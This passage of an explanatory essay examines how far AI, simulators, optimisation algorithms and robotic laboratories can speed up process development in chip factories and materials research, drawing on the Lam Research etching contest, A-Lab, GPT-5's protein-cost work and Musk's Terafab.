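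Factories can also shorten the wait itself. Wafers spend much of their time queueing for machines, and the queues are longest when the machines are busiest. Suppose a wafer spends four weeks in processing and eight in queues, and the machines are busy 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest queueing model, queueing time is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the machines are busy. Reducing u to 80 per cent cuts the queues to about three and a half weeks, so the factory can complete nearly seven rounds of trial and error a year instead of four. But it also makes 11 per cent fewer chips, which is a serious loss during a shortage.

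### Musk's "recursive loop"

Elon Musk argues for faster feedback in manufacturing. His planned Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, would make chips, memory and lithography masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) in one building. Sherwood News' *Musk’s Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet* quotes him describing an "incredibly fast recursive loop" in which engineers could make a mask, produce and test the chip, then make a better mask. EVwire's *Tesla Terafab is difficult but probably not rocket science says Elon Musk* reports that he also expects very high output to help engineers test changes quickly. Each factory would make only one design, which would simplify the flow of wafers.

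The argument about output holds for small improvements, as the 3,300-wafer example shows. Putting everything in one building would help less. If making a mask, shipping and testing add a month to the three months it takes to process a wafer, eliminating that month would allow four rounds a year instead of three.

When an analyst asked about Terafab during TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, answered that there are "no shortcuts" and that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Wei was talking about a possible competitor, but he also said that TSMC's own capacity was very tight, which gives the company a strong reason to build faster if it can.

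Better trial and error would mainly shorten the period after construction, when engineers find and fix the causes of faulty chips. This period lasts one to two years, which allows only four to eight full rounds of trial and error, so an AI system that learned twice as much from each wafer could shorten it substantially. Halving it would shorten the whole project by between an eighth and a quarter. The rest of the project is spent on construction and waiting for equipment.

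Terafab also shows that a large supply of chips requires much more than a fast loop. Musk wants it to produce a terawatt of computing a year, about 50 times what he says the world makes now. *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests this could take more than 150 factories and trillions of dollars. The first phase is a $16.8 billion investment, according to Fortune (2026), while TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 alone. Terafab would also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, of which ASML sold 48 in 2025, and faster experiments in Texas would not help ASML make more.

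### Simulators and small test pieces

The cheapest way to speed up trial and error is to replace experiments with simulations. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, built a simulator of plasma etching, in which a reactive gas cuts tiny holes into a wafer. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that each run takes less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. At that speed, the simulator could complete more than 50,000 runs a year, one after another. A real experiment costs over $1,000 for the wafer and the use of the plasma machine and electron microscope.

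But the simulator matched real etching only qualitatively. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the summary of a later talk about the work, calls it "not precisely predictive". The simulator was good enough to compare search methods, but a factory could not have relied on the recipes.

A simulator's errors matter more when it is used to search more recipes. Suppose recipes differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulator's errors are random and equally large. The best-looking of 10 recipes will seem 2.2 points better than average but will really be 1.1 points better. The best-looking of 10,000 will seem 5.4 points better but will really be 2.7 points better. The larger search still finds a better recipe, but the simulator overstates its quality by more, because the search also selects for favourable errors. Real simulators can be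 worse, because their errors tend to be largest where engineers have few measurements, which is where a new process is likely to lie.

Machine learning can make simulators faster and sometimes more accurate. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists a neural network that speeds up simulation of circuits containing advanced devices. *EPreNet* cites a network that predicted one measure of etching error to within 15 per cent on average, though its errors on unusual recipes may be much larger. Argonne, a US government laboratory, has built AI agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish, according to its *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026). The agents save researchers' time but don't make the simulated physics more accurate.

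Materials that look promising in simulation may be hard to make. According to Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark for chip materials, stacking memory directly on top of processors could cut the energy used per bit of data 10- to 100-fold, but the insulating layers in today's chips conduct heat too poorly to allow this. Seven AI models searched for better insulators and found between 1.3 and 4 materials per run that looked promising in simulation. Only one of these candidates had a plausible recipe for making it. Discovered Materials is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

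Engineers can also test part of a process on a real wafer. To tune an etch, they can put down the layer, cut the holes and examine them under a microscope, without the hundreds of other steps that a finished chip needs. This takes days instead of months and uses real chemistry, so it avoids many of a simulator's errors. But a partial test can miss the ways that steps affect one another. A hole with the right shape may deform when a later step heats the wafer, and engineers learn this only from a wafer that has gone through both steps.

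### Engineers against algorithms

If each experiment is expensive, it pays to choose it well. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for doing this. After each experiment, the program updates its prediction μ of how far any untried recipe will be from the target, along with its uncertainty σ. One version then tries the recipe with the lowest value of:

μ − κ · σ

The constant κ sets how much weight the program gives to exploring. Suppose κ is 1, and recipe A is predicted to land 10 units from the target, give or take 1, while recipe B is predicted to land 12 units away, give or take 4. Subtracting the uncertainty from the distance gives A a score of 9 and B a score of 8, and the program tries B because lower scores are better. B is worse on average, but it has a better chance of landing very close to the target, and testing it will provide more information.

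Kanarik and colleagues tested three such algorithms against people in a game based on Lam's simulator. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature, to etch a deep, narrow hole with six measurements all within tolerance. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. From 35,000 random tries, the researchers estimated the chance of success at 0.003 per cent, or about one in 33,000. Finding a successful recipe by guessing would therefore cost tens of millions of dollars.

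Three senior and three junior process engineers played. They approached the target quickly, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The juniors spent roughly twice as much as the seniors for the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Each algorithm then had 100 attempts to reach it for less.

| Who chose the recipes | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
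| Three algorithms, without help | cheaper than the engineer in 13 of 300 attempts |
| One attempt allowed to run past $105,000 | $739,000 |
| Engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

The algorithms did badly because they started with no information about plasma. Each began with 32 recipes scattered across the whole range, which used up nearly a third of the engineer's budget before the targeted search began. The engineers also saw pictures of the hole, which the algorithms could not use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* calls this a "little data problem", in which a model with few examples memorises them instead of learning the pattern.

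In the hybrid version, the engineer did the early exploration, narrowed the range of each setting and handed over the data. Narrowing the range alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. The algorithm then did the fine-tuning. It could change many settings at once, while the engineers almost always changed only one or two. If the engineer stopped too early, the algorithms were more likely to raise the cost than lower it, and if the engineer stopped too late, the extra experiments cost money without helping the algorithm much.

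However, halving the cost does not necessarily halve the time. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried only one recipe per batch. The hybrid's $52,000 would pay for about 10 batches of four recipes or 26 batches of one, so it could have needed more batches than the engineer did. A factory that needs results quickly might prefer an algorithm that chooses several recipes at once, even if a few were wasted.

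The contest covered one simulated step and used a single engineer as the standard. It also predated language models trained on much of the scientific literature, which might take over the engineer's part and make early exploration cheap too. Kanarik and colleagues expected built-in expertise to allow an earlier handover, but thought process engineering would always need new data close to each target.

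*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes later work on a real semiconductor. An automated system tuned four settings for growing films of gallium oxide, a candidate material for power electronics, and the researchers extracted a growth rule from its results. A person who followed the resulting strategy, adjusting one setting at a time, came close to the machine's best film in 58 runs. A rule that people can use elsewhere may be worth more than one good recipe, though four settings are much easier to tune by hand than 11.

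### Laboratories run by software

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The robots can work at night and record every detail, including the failures that papers leave out. But they are expensive to build and still break. The headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that graduate students often have to fix them remotely.

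Automated laboratories can also produce wrong results quickly. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days and called them new. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that A-Lab's software had misread many of the X-ray patterns it used to identify its products. They thought that none of the compounds was new, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were mixed more randomly than in the predicted structures. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better but defended the experiment as a demonstration of automated synthesis.

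Both sides agreed that the robots could mix and heat powders, but they disagreed about whether the software had interpreted the results correctly. If a laboratory uses misinterpreted results to choose its next experiments, it will choose them badly.

A-Lab's more recent work is less ambitious and probably more reliable. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) reports reactions between all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common ingredients, with experts checking the analysis of the X-ray patterns. Because the laboratory tested every pair, no experiment had to wait for the result of another. Testing every combination of three would take 15,180 reactions, so a laboratory soon needs a way to predict results. A follow-up, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), uses the data to predict the temperature at which two solids start to react.

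The largest recent demonstration was in biology. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to look for a cheaper way to make a protein, using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The cost of the ingredients fell 40 per cent, from the previous best of $698 per gram of protein to $422, SynBioBeta reports. *Using a GPT-5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the new mixture also made 27 per cent more protein per litre.

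Unlike the algorithms in Lam's contest, GPT-5 made good early proposals once it had a computer for data analysis and a web browser to look up papers. Many of the mixtures it proposed immediately beat the previous best, and it then took three rounds and two months to reach the 40 per cent reduction. This suggests a model that can read the literature may not need a human to make the first moves, at least for a process scientists have studied for years.

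The rounds were still slow. The project took six months, according to R&D World, or about a month per round, although researchers can measure such a reaction the day they run it. Most of each month must have gone on something else, so better automation could make the rounds much faster. People still had to handle ingredients and improve procedures. The project also covered only one protein, and the best mixture may change at larger scale because reactions on small plates get less oxygen than those in test tubes.

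Periodic Labs works on materials that matter more for industry. Its first laboratory mixes powders and heats them until they react, a method that is cheap to automate and can produce superconductors and magnets. When a simulation doesn't match the experimental result, the system corrects its model to fit the result, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Fedus says that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could understand. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained on its laboratory data to read X-ray patterns, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. A-Lab's critics said its software had misread such patterns, so better models could remove one of the main obstacles to running these laboratories quickly.

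### From the laboratory to the factory

So far, these laboratories have reported a cheaper protein, a table of reactions, a better film and a model for interpreting X-rays, but none has reported raising the output of a chip factory or a power station.

More ordinary machine learning has probably raised chip output. *EPreNet* reports that deep learning has significantly improved yield, the share of chips that work, partly because it can detect equipment drifting out of adjustment. But yield can't exceed 100 per cent, so a factory where 80 per cent of chips work could gain at most 25 per cent more working chips. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's compute increases by that much in less than three months.

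New materials could bring larger gains, but they would take longer. If AI found a better insulator for stacked chips in a simulation, engineers would still have to make it, deposit it evenly on a wafer, keep it from contaminating the machines and make sure it survived hundreds of other manufacturing steps. If that took eight full rounds in the factory, it would add two years, however quickly AI had found the material. Small test pieces would eliminate some of those rounds, and good simulations might eliminate others, but the last few would still need finished wafers.

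Fast experiments matter even less for electricity in the near term, because engineers already know how to build working gas turbines, solar farms and transformers. The delays come from manufacturing, construction and connecting to the grid.
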